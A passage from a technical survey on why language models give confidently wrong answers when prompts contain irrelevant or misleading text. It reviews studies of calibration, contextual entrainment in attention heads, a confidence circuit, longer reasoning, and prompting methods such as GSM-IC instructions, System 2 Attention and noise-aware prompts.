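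Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, trace part of the problem to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 22,000 factual questions, before and after this training. Each model gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 before the training, and 560 to 2,061 after it. Chat formatting explains some of the increase, but three of the trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as their raw versions when given the same bare prompts.

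Huang and colleagues then sampled each high-confidence question ten more times. In the trained models, 68.4% of the errors were stable, meaning that repeated samples gave the same false name or fact. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 in the raw models but only 0.51 in the trained ones. Five defences applied at answering time, including self-consistency and entropy thresholds, each removed at most about 8% of the high-confidence errors when they had to keep at least 97% of the right answers.

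Their sampling settings probably exaggerate the repetition. At each step, the software kept only the most likely tokens, just enough to cover 90% of the probability. If one token had a probability above 0.9, it was the only one kept, so every sample had to repeat it. The errors consisted mostly of such tokens. Many real systems use similar settings, though, so their users would see the same repetition. Ma and colleagues found semantic entropy more useful, with an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

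Given these results, GSM-IC's success with voting may not carry over to current models. If assistant training makes samples more alike, a distractor that once misled 12 of 20 samples might now mislead all 20 or none. Nobody seems to have repeated the GSM-IC vote on recent models and reported how often all the samples agreed on a wrong answer.

### Changing the context instead of the random seed

Sampling changes only the random seed, which controls the choice of tokens. Testing whether the prompt misled the model requires changing the prompt, and the most direct way is to remove one passage or sentence at a time and ask again. In the bakery problem, ten samples may all give 16 with the sentence about the loaves and all give 19 without it. Neither set shows any uncertainty by itself, but the difference between them shows that the answer depends on that sentence.

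If removing a passage changes the answer, that is a warning but doesn't prove the original answer was wrong, because removing a gold passage can change the answer too. The method also needs at least one extra query for every passage removed. If two passages mislead the model in the same way, removing only one of them may not change the answer.

Removing all the passages at once gives the closed-book answer, which costs only one extra query. Soudani and colleagues use it in a correction function that rescales the uncertainty $U$ of an answer given with a document:

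$$U_{\text{corrected}} = \bigl(k_4 - k_1 E - k_2 R_{\text{old}} - k_3 R_{\text{new}}\bigr)\,U$$

$E$ is the probability that the closed-book answer and the new answer have the same meaning. $R_{\text{old}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ measure how well the document supports each of them. When the support scores came from MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, the best weights were 0.05 for $k_1$ and $k_2$, 0.90 for $k_3$ and 1.20 for $k_4$. The function multiplies uncertainty by 1.20 if the answer changes and the document supports neither version, and by 0.20 if the answer stays the same and the document fully supports it.

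With search results from the Contriever encoder, this correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama-2 from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. For Mistral, the gains were at most 0.04, and the AUROC on TriviaQA fell by about 0.01. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking whether the document supports the new answer, because the comparison with the closed-book answer has a weight of only 0.05.

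The correction multiplies the uncertainty score, so it cannot change a score of zero. If ten samples give the same wrong answer, the degree measure is 0 and stays 0 even when multiplied by 1.20. The correction works better with a measure whose minimum is above zero. One of the similarity scores, based on eigenvalues, equals 1 when all samples agree, so the correction can raise it to 1.20 or lower it to 0.20. Semantic entropy in these tests can also be nonzero for unanimous samples, because this version does not scale the probabilities to add up to 1.

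The correction would fail on a misleading passage, which supports the wrong answer and would lower the uncertainty. It should work better on an irrelevant passage because such a passage supports no answer. But Soudani and colleagues did not test the corrected scores with their random documents, so it is unknown how much the correction helps with irrelevant text.

Other methods examine the passages, or the steps that use them, more closely. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) predicts how useful each passage is to a particular model and estimates the chance of error from those predictions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025) alter individual steps in systems that search and reason in several rounds, which changes what the system searches for next and therefore what it reads.

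### Adding distractors on purpose

Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, go the other way and add distractors to see whether the answer survives. The method first records the model's answer $\hat{y}$ and its confidence $p$. For each of the other options, it then adds a distractor in favour of that option, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is" followed by the option, and asks again. From the $m$ new answers $y_j$ and their confidences $p_j$, it computes two kinds of instability:

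$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[y_j \ne \hat{y}]\,p_j \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j\Bigr|$$

CaliDist combines two measures into a reliability score, $(1-\mu)/\delta$. The first, $\mu$, is high when the distractors often change the answer and the model is confident in the new one. The second, $\delta$, is the change in average confidence. A tiny constant added to $\delta$ prevents division by zero. CaliDist rescales the score to between 0 and 10, converts it into a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the original confidence by that factor. In one of the paper's examples, a model starts at 90% confidence but switches confidently to other answers under distraction, so CaliDist lowers its confidence to 24%. If the model had kept its answer and confidence, the adjusted confidence would have stayed at about 90%.

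Answers that stayed the same when distractors were added were much more likely to be right. Averaged over seven classification datasets, CaliDist lowered the expected calibration error of Qwen3-8B to between 0.04 and 0.05, depending on the style of distractor, compared with 0.26 for self-consistency with 15 samples. For a question with four options, CaliDist can work with three distracted prompts, so it also takes less compute.

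Self-consistency sampling can fail badly. On MSciNLI, which asks how two sentences from scientific papers relate, Qwen3-8B's ECE and Brier score with this method were both 0.401. Both scores would be about 0.4 if all 15 samples agreed on every question and 40% of the answers were wrong.

CaliDist's large improvement in ECE overstates its advantage, because the method fits two parameters on 200 questions with known answers and the sampling methods had no such adjustment. On MSciNLI, assigning 60% confidence to every answer would give an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.24, compared with CaliDist's best of 0.226. AUROC is a better test because it depends only on the order of the scores.

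| Dataset | Original confidence | Self-consistency | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSciNLI | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Twitter PPDB | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

These AUROC scores, all for Qwen3-8B, show that the model's reactions to distractors help identify wrong answers. Using these reactions improves AUROC by 4 to 10 points over the model's original confidence, and by much more over self-consistency.

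Most of the distractors argue for a wrong option, so they are misleading rather than irrelevant. In the test closest to GSM-IC, Jawad and Caragea added irrelevant numbers, about the same size as the model's answer, to GSM8K math problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, CaliDist had a slightly lower ECE than self-consistency (ordinary voting), at 0.055 against 0.061, but a much worse Brier score, at 0.141 against 0.078. For Qwen3-8B, CaliDist also had a lower ECE but a slightly worse Brier score.

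The benefit also depends on how the model expresses confidence. With token probabilities, CaliDist lowered GPT-4o-mini's average ECE from 0.21 to between 0.03 and 0.04. With verbal confidence, the ECE started at 0.12 and stayed between 0.11 and 0.12. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern, so the method may do little for users who see only the text of an answer.

CaliDist added distractors to ordinary questions, but a user's prompt may already contain the distractor that caused the error. If the sentence about the loaves led the model to answer 16, and the model still answers 16 when someone suggests 12 or 20, CaliDist would treat the answer as reliable. Removing sentences from the prompt could expose that mistake even if adding distractors does not.

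## Why a distracted model can stay confident

For a model to answer 16 in the bakery problem with 95% confidence, it has to use the 3 loaves in its calculation and still state high confidence. This involves roughly four steps. The model takes in the distractor, treats it as worth using, reasons with it, and then states a confidence. Researchers have studied each step separately, mostly in different models. Some edited the prompt or switched off part of the network and measured how the output changed. Others only compared right answers with wrong ones, which can reveal a pattern but not its cause.

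### Attention to the distractor

*Lost in the Noise* reports that a small model paid more attention to distractors when it answered wrongly, which is a comparison of the second kind. One prompt mentions a cat and a dog, then adds an irrelevant sentence about the probability that they have certain weights.

That attention may have caused the errors, but the reverse is also possible. Once a response has started a calculation with the cat's weight, the model has to attend to that number to continue. Prompts with more distractors could also increase both errors and attention, simply because they contain more distracting text. A model may also attend to a distractor as part of ruling it out, as the paper acknowledges.

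A causal test has to change how the model uses the distractor. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on short factual prompts in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They first found that any token in the context becomes more likely to be the next output token, an effect they call contextual entrainment. If the sentence "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" comes before a question about the colour of mangoes, "Ottawa" becomes a more likely answer. Even a single random word has this effect. Such tokens usually start with a probability below one in a thousand, which the context can multiply by 10 to 100.

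Niu and colleagues then searched Llama-3.1-8B for the attention heads responsible. For questions about capital cities, the search picked out 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. The table shows the effect of setting the output of these heads to zero. The lead is the right answer's raw score minus the distracting answer's.

| | All heads on | 36 heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, no distractor | 10.76 | 11.62 |
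| Lead, with distractor | 7.69 | 13.20 |
| Average rank of the distracting answer, no distractor | 1,757 | 1,707 |
| Average rank of the distracting answer, with distractor | 38 | 1,290 |

A lead of 10.76 makes the right answer about 47,000 times as likely as the distracting one. The distractor cut this to about 2,200 times, and switching off the heads more than reversed the loss. The right capital ranked first in all four conditions, so entrainment alone caused no errors here. Entrainment is more likely to cause errors when the model is less sure. On questions about the colour of a fruit's flesh, the lead with a distractor was only 0.97, so the right answer was less than three times as likely as the distracting one.

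*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested whether such heads also affect accuracy. The distractors were true statements about something else, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. Across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these statements lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Switching off 2% to 4% of the heads raised accuracy to 64.5%, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 58.8%.

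That recovers less than a quarter of the loss, but one model dominates the average. The base version of Gemma-2-9B, which isn't trained as an assistant, fell from 61.5% to 7.8%, and switching off random heads helped it slightly more than switching off the chosen ones. In the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, the distractor lowered the score by 5.1 points, and switching off the chosen heads recovered 4.5 of them.

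The heads seem to do more than pass on distractors. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) put a true but irrelevant fact in front of questions on 19 kinds of relation, again with Llama-3.1-8B. On average, switching off 80 heads restored 146% of the correct answer's lead that the distractors had taken away. Removing only the distractor's influence would restore about 100%, so these heads probably also affect how the model weighs the two answers in other ways.

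Together with Qu and Gomes's experiment on math problems, this is good evidence that attention heads help determine whether a distractor changes an answer. None of these experiments measured a model's stated confidence.

### Relevance and credibility

A prompt often contains several pieces of text that a model could use. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models choose between them. They collected disputed yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and found web pages supporting each answer. They gave a model one paragraph from each side and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model's answer agreed with it:

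$$\text{WR}(p_{\text{yes}}, q) = \Pr\bigl[f(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}}, q) = \text{yes}\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model's answer to question $q$, and the probability is taken over the opposing paragraphs $p_{\text{no}}$. Each paragraph was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs, in both orders.

Paragraphs that closely resembled the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. This is only a correlation, so Wan and colleagues also edited the paragraphs. An opening line beginning "The following text is about the question" raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered the win rate. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a paragraph.

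These edits test the causal effect of the input, and they help explain why passages that resemble the question are so distracting. But both paragraphs supported an answer, so the test used conflicting context. Irrelevant context, such as a passage about sourdough, gives the model no answer to choose. The models tested are also old, and included Llama 2, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude.

Wan and colleagues had removed web addresses and publication dates, so the models could judge credibility only from the text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of naming sources. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers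 to private individuals and social media users. However, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

So models use credibility when a label makes it obvious. Neither study directly compared the effect of relevance with that of a named source, so it is unclear whether models would favor a highly relevant passage from an anonymous account over a less relevant one from a government agency.

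Both studies also found signs that models are poor judges of their evidence. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate single paragraphs from 1 to 5, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs won. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to conflicts that the models had no way to resolve. When no sources were named, the average probability of this option was 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2% for OLMo-2 32B, and 59.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, the most cautious model listed.

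### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may notice that a distractor is irrelevant, but it also has more opportunity to find a use for it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that need almost no reasoning. A prompt might begin with "You have an apple and an orange", add one to five distractors, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. The distractors were statements with irrelevant numbers, such as probabilities, in one set of 2,500 questions and pieces of Python code in another set of 2,500.

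The nine models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled tests, they asked for more or less reasoning, or turned it off where possible. In the natural tests, they let each model decide how long to reason, sampled five responses per question and ranked them by length.

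| Model | Distractors | Test | Accuracy as reasoning grew longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Numbers | Controlled | Nearly 100% → 85–90% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Code | Controlled | Nearly 100% → about 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Five with numbers | Natural | 70% → 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Numbers | Controlled | Little change |
| o3 | Numbers | Controlled | Little change |
| o3 | Code | Controlled | Rose |

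The controlled tests are better evidence of cause, because the researchers set the amount of reasoning. In the natural tests, a response may be long because the distractor had already misled the model. DeepSeek R1's fall to 30%, the most dramatic figure, comes from a natural test and did not appear in the controlled one. The evidence that longer reasoning itself does harm is stronger for Claude Opus 4.

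The written reasoning suggests how this happens. Models often started with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then returned to the details and answered incorrectly. They also tried to use everything in the prompt. This is sensible for most problems, since people rarely include facts for no reason, but it fails when some of the facts are irrelevant.

Irrelevant text sometimes helped. In another version, Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions like famous puzzles. In one, they gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. OpenAI's o3 did better on these questions when they added more distractors, probably because the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the model stopped applying the well-known solution.

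Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM-IC, the math problems with one irrelevant sentence, so even these models don't show the effect on every task. Later evidence is mixed. *Lost in the Noise* reports that accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer in prompts with distractors, but this is again a correlation. In *QMFOL*, 20 distractors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy much less when it reasoned first. The results may differ because the logic problems in *QMFOL* need reasoning and the fruit question does not. Nobody seems to have repeated the counting test on the leading models of 2026.

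Gema and colleagues found that more reasoning does not always remove a distractor's influence. They did not ask the models to report their confidence, so the results don't show whether longer responses ended with more or less certainty.

### Stating a confidence

After the model answers 16, asking how confident it is gives it another chance to detect the mistake. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to find what determines the confidence they report. Each model first answered a factual question, then rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99.

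Before the model writes its rating, it assigns a raw score to each possible next token. Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores for a set of high ratings $\mathcal{H}$ (from 70 to 99) and subtracted the average for a set of low ones $\mathcal{L}$ (from 0 to 30):

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{H}} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{L}} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the score for the first token of rating $c$. A high $L$ means that the model leans towards a high rating.

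Zhao and colleagues then took questions that the model had got wrong, replaced its answer in the conversation with the true one, and asked it to rate its confidence again. This often made the model less confident. They selected the cases where confidence fell sharply and traced which parts of the network produced the difference. These parts, which they call a circuit, were mostly in the middle and later layers and largely the same across datasets. Removing the circuit's 3,000 strongest connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the lean towards high ratings.

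They also intervened on the ten most important components while the model was choosing its rating. One method, mean ablation, replaces each component's output with its average from the prompts that contained the true answer. The other, steering, subtracts part of the difference that the model's own wrong answer makes:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The component's output is $h$, and $v$ is its average output with the model's own wrong answer minus its average output with the true answer inserted. The strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. On PopQA, mean ablation lowered Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.018, and steering lowered Qwen's from 0.492 to 0.111.

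The lower ECE shows that the circuit affects how high the confidence ratings are, but not that the new ratings separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Platt scaling, a standard correction that can lower all the ratings without changing their order, reduced Llama's ECE further, to 0.008. After mean ablation, Llama's Brier score was 0.161, almost the same as the 0.160 that a model would score if it got a fifth of its answers right and gave every answer 20% confidence.

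### True answers and the model's own answers

A control experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives the most useful result for explaining distractors. Replacing a wrong answer with the right one changes its wording as well as its correctness, so they repeated the search on Qwen2.5-3B with other replacements. In one example, the model had given a man's occupation as "architect" when the right answer was "politician".

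| Replacement for "architect" | Type of answer | Average change in $L$ | Top ten components in common with the main search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | True | −8.50 | 10 |
| Political leader | True, worded differently | −8.24 | 9 |
| Priest | Wrong but plausible | −7.71 | 10 |
| Board game | Unrelated | −8.68 | 7 |

The true answer lowered confidence about as much as "board game" did. All four replacements were answers the model had not given itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to and hardly at all to whether that answer is true.

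This conclusion is limited because the search used only wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply lowered confidence. In cases where inserting the truth raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. The models therefore seem to have other parts that can respond to a correct answer, even if this circuit does not.

The circuit could raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer caused by a distractor. If the sentence about the loaves leads the model to answer 16, then 16 is the model's own answer, and the circuit would push up the rating for 16 just as it would for 19. This would explain why confidence stays high after a right answer turns wrong, but not why average stated confidence rose in *NOVA* when the researchers added irrelevant passages.

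The link to distractors is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues did not add any to their prompts. Their models were also small. In a further check on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit was in a similar place and steering again lowered ECE, but that model is still much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Testing the whole chain

Two steps are well established in small open models. Words in the prompt become more likely as answers, partly through identifiable attention heads, and a compact circuit raises the model's stated confidence. Wan and colleagues' edits show that resemblance to the question affects which evidence a model follows, but they tested only older models and conflicting passages. The harm from longer reasoning is established for some 2025 models on some very simple questions. No study has followed one distractor through all the steps to a confident wrong answer.

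An experiment could test the possible explanations, which predict different results, using an open model and questions that it answers correctly until an irrelevant sentence is added. For the bakery problem, for example, researchers would write either 19 or 16 into the conversation as the model's answer, with and without the sentence about the loaves, and ask the model how confident it is each time.

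| If confidence depends on | 19, no distractor | 16, no distractor | 19, with distractor | 16, with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is true | High | Low | High | Low |
| Whether the model would give that answer itself | High | Low | Low | High |
| Neither | High | High | High | High |

If the second row were right, the researchers would switch off the attention heads that carry the distractor's influence and repeat the test. The model should then answer 19 again and lose its confidence in 16, with the sentence about the loaves still in the prompt. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads should have neither effect.

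## Prompts that tell the model to ignore irrelevant text

Unlike switching off attention heads, changing a prompt doesn't require access to a model's internals. The simplest prompt tells the model that it can ignore irrelevant information. Longer methods have the model look for irrelevant parts first, or rewrite the input without them. Most tests of these prompts measured accuracy but not confidence, so a prompt known to improve accuracy may still leave the model just as confident in its remaining errors.

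### The instruction in GSM-IC

Shi and colleagues began their GSM-IC prompts with an instruction to solve grade-school math problems, followed by the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." A worked example and the new problem came next. The first instruction made no significant difference by itself, so the gains must come from the second.

They also tried teaching by example. In the standard worked example, Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more, so they have 12 together. The altered version adds "Liz has 4 peaches", but its solution doesn't mention the peaches. The table shows code-davinci-002's accuracy on problems with an irrelevant sentence.

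| Prompting method | Neither | Instruction | Distractor in the worked example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.4% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 78.1% |
| Least-to-most | 77.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| Writing a program | 54.4% | 56.7% | 62.2% | 63.2% |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the irrelevant sentence had lowered the score by 22.6 points, and the instruction recovered 5.4 of them. A majority vote over 20 samples recovered 15.7 but requires generating 20 answers instead of one. The instruction helped consistency more, raising the number of original problems that the model solved in every tested version from 6 to 15 out of 100. On text-davinci-003, the instruction added 2.9 points with chain-of-thought prompting and only 0.4 with least-to-most prompting.

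The instruction did little harm on ordinary problems. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 58.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and rose from 59.8% to 60.3% with least-to-most. The instruction also added 1 to 2.6 points on questions about football reports, which naturally contain irrelevant details.

When the prompt included the instruction to ignore irrelevant text, going from one worked example to four raised accuracy on GSM8K from 58.8% to 66.5%, but lowered it from 76.0% to 70.6% on GSM-IC problems that need more than two steps. Shi and colleagues suspect that the model copies the examples too closely.

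The experiments did not measure confidence. If code-davinci-002 had stated 95% for every answer, the gain in accuracy alone would have lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.226 to 0.172, but a user still could not have told the wrong answers from the right ones from its stated confidence.

### Identifying irrelevant conditions first

The GSM-IC instruction does not tell the model which information is irrelevant. Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, try to supply that. Their method has four steps:

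1. A program splits the problem into conditions, each with at most one quantity, and a final question.
2. An encoder turns each condition $c_i$ and the question $q$ into lists of numbers. The program computes how similar each condition is to the question, and how similar it is on average to the other $n-1$ conditions:

$$s_i^{(q)} = \cos(\mathbf{c}_i, \mathbf{q}) \qquad s_i^{(c)} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\cos(\mathbf{c}_i, \mathbf{c}_j)$$

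3. If either score is below 0.5, the condition becomes a suspect. The program shows the language model the whole problem and asks whether that condition is relevant to solving it.
4. The program puts the model's replies at the top of a new prompt, tells the model to consider them and ignore the irrelevant conditions, and asks for a solution.

If the program finds no suspects, it uses the plain GSM-IC instruction.

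One of the paper's examples shows why the third step is necessary. Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question asks for Steve's height in inches. The similarity scores flag both Mary's height and "He grows 6 inches" as possibly irrelevant, but the right answer, 72, depends on Steve's growth. The model has to classify that sentence as relevant before solving the problem.

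The scores can also miss a distractor. In GSM-IC, distractors on the problem's topic did the most harm, and they are also the most likely to score above 0.5. In the bakery problem, the sentence about the shop next door selling 3 loaves resembles the one about selling 5 rolls. If that distractor passed both tests, the program would never ask the model about it.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, on two sets of GSM-IC problems and on SingleEq, a set of simpler problems that they say contain no irrelevant conditions. The prompts in the table have no worked examples.

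| Prompt | GSM-IC, two steps | GSM-IC, more than two steps | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 87.0% | 82.0% | 90.3% |
| Plain instruction to ignore | 89.2% | 84.4% | 94.4% |
| Delete the conditions judged irrelevant | 89.2% | 84.8% | Not reported |
| Identify and ignore | 92.7% | 88.6% | 97.8% |

Identifying the conditions improved on step-by-step prompting by 5.7 and 6.6 points on GSM-IC. It also gained 7.5 points on SingleEq, where the problems contained no irrelevant text. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from having the model discuss a problem's conditions before solving it, which could help with or without a distractor.

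Deleting the conditions worked less well than telling the model to ignore them. Wu and colleagues explain that the model sometimes marks a useful condition as irrelevant. The model can still use that condition if it stays in the prompt, but cannot solve the problem once the program deletes it.

The best version adds eight worked examples, chosen because their conditions have little similarity to their questions. It reached 96.0% and 94.1% on the two GSM-IC sets. Much of that accuracy comes from the examples, since a prompt with them but without the identification step reached 92.7% and 89.5%. In another comparison, adding the identification step to a prompt with worked examples was about as accurate as a vote over ten answers and took a quarter to half the time.

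This study did not measure confidence either. The replies in the third step could raise the model's confidence in a right or a wrong answer. If the model has just declared the loaves irrelevant, it may be more confident in 19. If it has wrongly declared them relevant, the new prompt contains an argument for 16, and the model may be more confident in that answer.

### Rewriting the input

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, go further and remove the original text before the model answers. The name comes from psychology, where "System 2" means slow, deliberate thinking. Despite the name, the method does not alter the attention mechanism inside the network. It uses the language model twice:

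$$x' \sim \text{LLM}\bigl(P(x)\bigr) \qquad y \sim \text{LLM}(x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, and $P(x)$ is a prompt that asks the model to extract the useful context and write it separately from the question. The model then generates its answer, $y$, from only the rewritten input, $x'$. For the bakery problem, a good rewrite would keep the trays and the sale of 5 rolls, leave out the loaves, and end by asking how many rolls remain.

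*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an example in which a user asks about an American actor and includes an opinion about the answer. LLaMA-2-70B-chat wrongly agrees with the user, but answers correctly after rewriting the prompt without the opinion. The opinion is misleading rather than irrelevant, so this example does not show how well the method handles text like the sentence about the loaves. Weston and Sukhbaatar also tested the method on math word problems with irrelevant information, where it beat ordinary prompting, as it did on factual questions and long-form writing. Like the GSM-IC scores, these results come from an earlier generation of models.

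Rewriting has the same weakness as deleting conditions. The model that writes $x'$ has read the distractor, so it may keep the distractor or drop something useful. If the rewrite leaves out the sale of 5 rolls, the model will answer 24, and its confidence may well be high because 24 is the right answer to the rewritten problem. A user who sees only the answer and the confidence percentage cannot detect this error, so a system that rewrites prompts should also show the rewritten text.

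### Prompting and context engineering on NoisyBench

In a more recent test of accuracy, *Lost in the Noise* tried Corpus-in-Context prompting on NoisyBench with three open models. This method helps a model find and reason over relevant material in a large collection of documents within the prompt. That differs from telling a model to ignore irrelevant text, so the results do not show how well the GSM-IC sentence works. Each cell in the table gives the harmonic mean of 11 scores, first with the ordinary prompt and then with Corpus-in-Context prompting.

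| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Related distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 → 34.8 | 34.8 → 32.6 | 24.6 → 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6 → 12.0 | 23.0 → 16.7 | 6.3 → 14.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.5 → 45.6 | 49.4 → 48.6 | 41.6 → 42.2 |

Five of the nine averages rose, but four of those rose by less than a point. All three models did worse with random chats. The only large gain was in one model's average, which rose from 6.3 to 14.4. This is partly an effect of the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to a simulated shop task where the model's score rose from 0.8% to 3.5%. Its ordinary average rose from 26.8 to 33.2, mainly because of two alignment tests. Its score on SealQA, a set of search-based questions, fell from 21.1% to 13.2%.

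The researchers also tried three forms of context engineering, meaning automatic methods for choosing and organising what goes into a prompt. One repeatedly revises the prompt, another keeps notes in an external memory, and the third arranges the context as a playbook. None noticeably improved robustness, and they sometimes left distractors in or removed information the task required. All three rely on language models to do the organising, so distractors can mislead them too, as can happen with System 2 Attention.

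### A prompt designed for calibration

Liu and colleagues directly tested how a noise-aware prompt affects a model's confidence. They instructed the model to ignore irrelevant passages and to answer from memory when the passages conflict or when none of them helps.

The plain prompt asks for an answer and a confidence level but leaves out these rules. In the main test, each model received three passages, some of them written to be misleading, related or irrelevant. In a second test, the passages came from a real search with the Contriever encoder. The table shows averages over four datasets, with the plain prompt first and the noise-aware prompt second.

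| Model | ECE, written passages | AUROC, written passages | ECE, real search | AUROC, real search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 → 0.314 | 0.605 → 0.667 | 0.472 → 0.318 | 0.616 → 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 → 0.323 | 0.730 → 0.697 | 0.517 → 0.336 | 0.615 → 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 → 0.373 | 0.657 → 0.615 | 0.429 → 0.409 | 0.684 → 0.633 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 → 0.388 | 0.654 → 0.571 | 0.548 → 0.531 | 0.609 → 0.556 |

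With the written passages, ECE fell for all four models, but AUROC rose only for Llama. For the other three, the rules most likely lowered confidence on right answers as well as wrong ones. Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy for this prompt alongside these scores, so higher accuracy may also have contributed to the lower ECE.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. With the plain prompt, it gives 95% confidence to all five right answers and three of the wrong ones, and 85% to the other two. With the noise-aware prompt, it gives every answer 60%.

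| | Plain prompt | Noise-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 93% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The second set of percentages is much closer to the true accuracy of 50%, so a user will rightly be more cautious. But with the plain prompt, the user could have avoided two errors by rejecting every answer below 90%. With the noise-aware prompt, no threshold separates any of the errors from the right answers, so confidence is less useful to a program that decides which answers to pass on.

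Llama's average gain in AUROC is also less reliable than it appears, because more than 60% of it comes from Bamboogle, by far the smallest dataset, where AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.793. On the other three datasets, AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.04, which is about the margin of error. The loss for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is clearer. On those three datasets, its AUROC fell from 0.64–0.67 to 0.52–0.54, which is close to random guessing.

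The prompt had somewhat different effects with real search results. ECE and AUROC both improved for Llama and Qwen. For the two DeepSeek models, which are trained to reason at length, ECE improved slightly but AUROC clearly worsened. With only two models of each type, this pattern may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to test the prompt on a particular model before relying on it.

Some of the improvement for Llama and Qwen may come from reasoning rather than from the rules. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the rules lowered Llama's ECE from 0.411 to 0.377 and Qwen's from 0.366 to 0.335 on the written passages. Compared with that prompt, the rules lowered Qwen's ECE by only another 0.012 but also lowered its AUROC by 0.029. Asking the DeepSeek models for step-by-step reasoning raised their ECE.

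The rules themselves may be sound, since fine-tuning on responses that followed them improved both scores for all four models. Without that fine-tuning, a model may not apply them reliably. To follow the rules, a model has to recognise which passages conflict and which are irrelevant. If it lowers its confidence whenever anything looks suspicious, it will also do so for answers that a gold passage supports.

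The scores mix all three kinds of passage, so they do not show what the prompt does for irrelevant text alone. Misleading passages raised ECE far more than irrelevant ones in the earlier tests, so most of the improvement here could come from the model being more cautious about conflicts.

### Telling the model when to abstain

GRAB-RAG changes the passages while keeping the questions the same. Setiawan compared three prompts in it, with a focus on abstention. The first tells the model to answer using only the context. The second adds that if the context "does not contain enough information to answer the question", the model should abstain and leave the answer empty. The third has the model analyse whether the context is sufficient, reason step by step, and then decide.

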